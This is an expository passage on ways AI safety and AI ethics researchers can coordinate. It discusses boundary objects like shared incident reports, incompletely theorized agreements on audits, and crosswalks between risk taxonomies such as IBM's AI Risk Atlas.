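People who need to work together can share something more limited than a taxonomy. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer described an example in their 1989 study of a natural history museum in Berkeley. Amateur collectors, trappers and professional biologists all handled the same specimens but wanted them for different reasons. Star and Griesemer called such things "boundary objects", which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all to recognise. The groups didn't have to agree on what the specimens were for, as long as they recorded basic facts about them in a standard way.

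A report of an AI incident could serve the same purpose. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to patients who write in dialect. The shared record would contain the date, the system, what happened and the evidence for it. An ethics researcher could classify the incident as unequal service, a safety researcher as a failed safeguard, and a lawyer as a possible breach of consumer law.

This arrangement preserves each group's categories, but the shared part contains little information. A funder can find out how many incidents were safety failures only from someone who has applied their own definition to the records. Each group will also want extra fields on the form, and somebody has to refuse most of them or people will stop filling it in.

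Another middle course is to agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorized agreement" and used it to explain how judges with different philosophies can reach the same decision. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy, proposing that researchers focused on near-term problems and those focused on long-term ones cooperate on selected policies that serve both, while each side keeps its own perspective.

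Researchers in both AI safety and AI ethics may support independent audits. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* finds that 13 of the 38 safety papers that bridge the fields address public oversight, which includes auditing and incident reporting, as do 7 of the 26 ethics papers that confront AI safety. These numbers are small, but they suggest that even critics who reject the other side's outlook may want some of the same institutions.

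Such an agreement works only if it is specific. Supporters of "chip security" who want different designs have the opposite kind of agreement, since they use the same term but support different policies. An agreement on audits, for example, would have to state who appoints the auditors and what they can see.

The drawback of leaving out the reasons is that they may be needed later. If auditors only have time to test for discrimination or for help with cyberattacks, but not both, the agreement gives them no basis for choosing. It also can't cover questions on which the two sides want opposite things.

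Crosswalks are the most technical of the three courses. IBM's AI Risk Atlas groups risks by whether they arise from a model's inputs, its inference, its outputs, or non-technical matters. Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of open-source tools described by Bagehorn and colleagues, stores the Atlas alongside other taxonomies and records links between their entries. These links connect categories with related meanings, whereas anchors and hooks connect policy instruments that build on one another.

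The Atlas entry for "hallucination", for example, covers false or unfounded output. It links to "confabulation" in NIST's framework and "overreliance" in a list from OWASP, a software security organisation. "Confabulation" is close to a synonym, but "overreliance" means trusting a model too much, and a model can hallucinate without anyone believing it. The link to "overreliance" is useful to someone looking for guidance, but anyone who used it to pool data would be adding up different things. The format IBM uses for its mappings can record whether a match is exact or only related, so map-makers can warn readers about this.

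A crosswalk lets organisations keep the taxonomies they already use, and IBM's tools also accept new ones from users. However, it loses some accuracy because going from one framework to another through a central scheme takes two translations. If each preserves the right meaning 90% of the time, both together preserve it about 81% of the time (0.9²). That may be acceptable when the alternative is 2,701 separate tables, but Bagehorn and colleagues do not report testing the accuracy of their links.

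The central scheme can also become a standard by default, controlled by a single company. IBM uses the Atlas with business customers, and the tools' recommended remedies include IBM's own software for detecting harmful output. The tools are open source, so others can copy or change them, which limits IBM's control. But anyone who does so would also have to recheck the links whenever either linked taxonomy changes.
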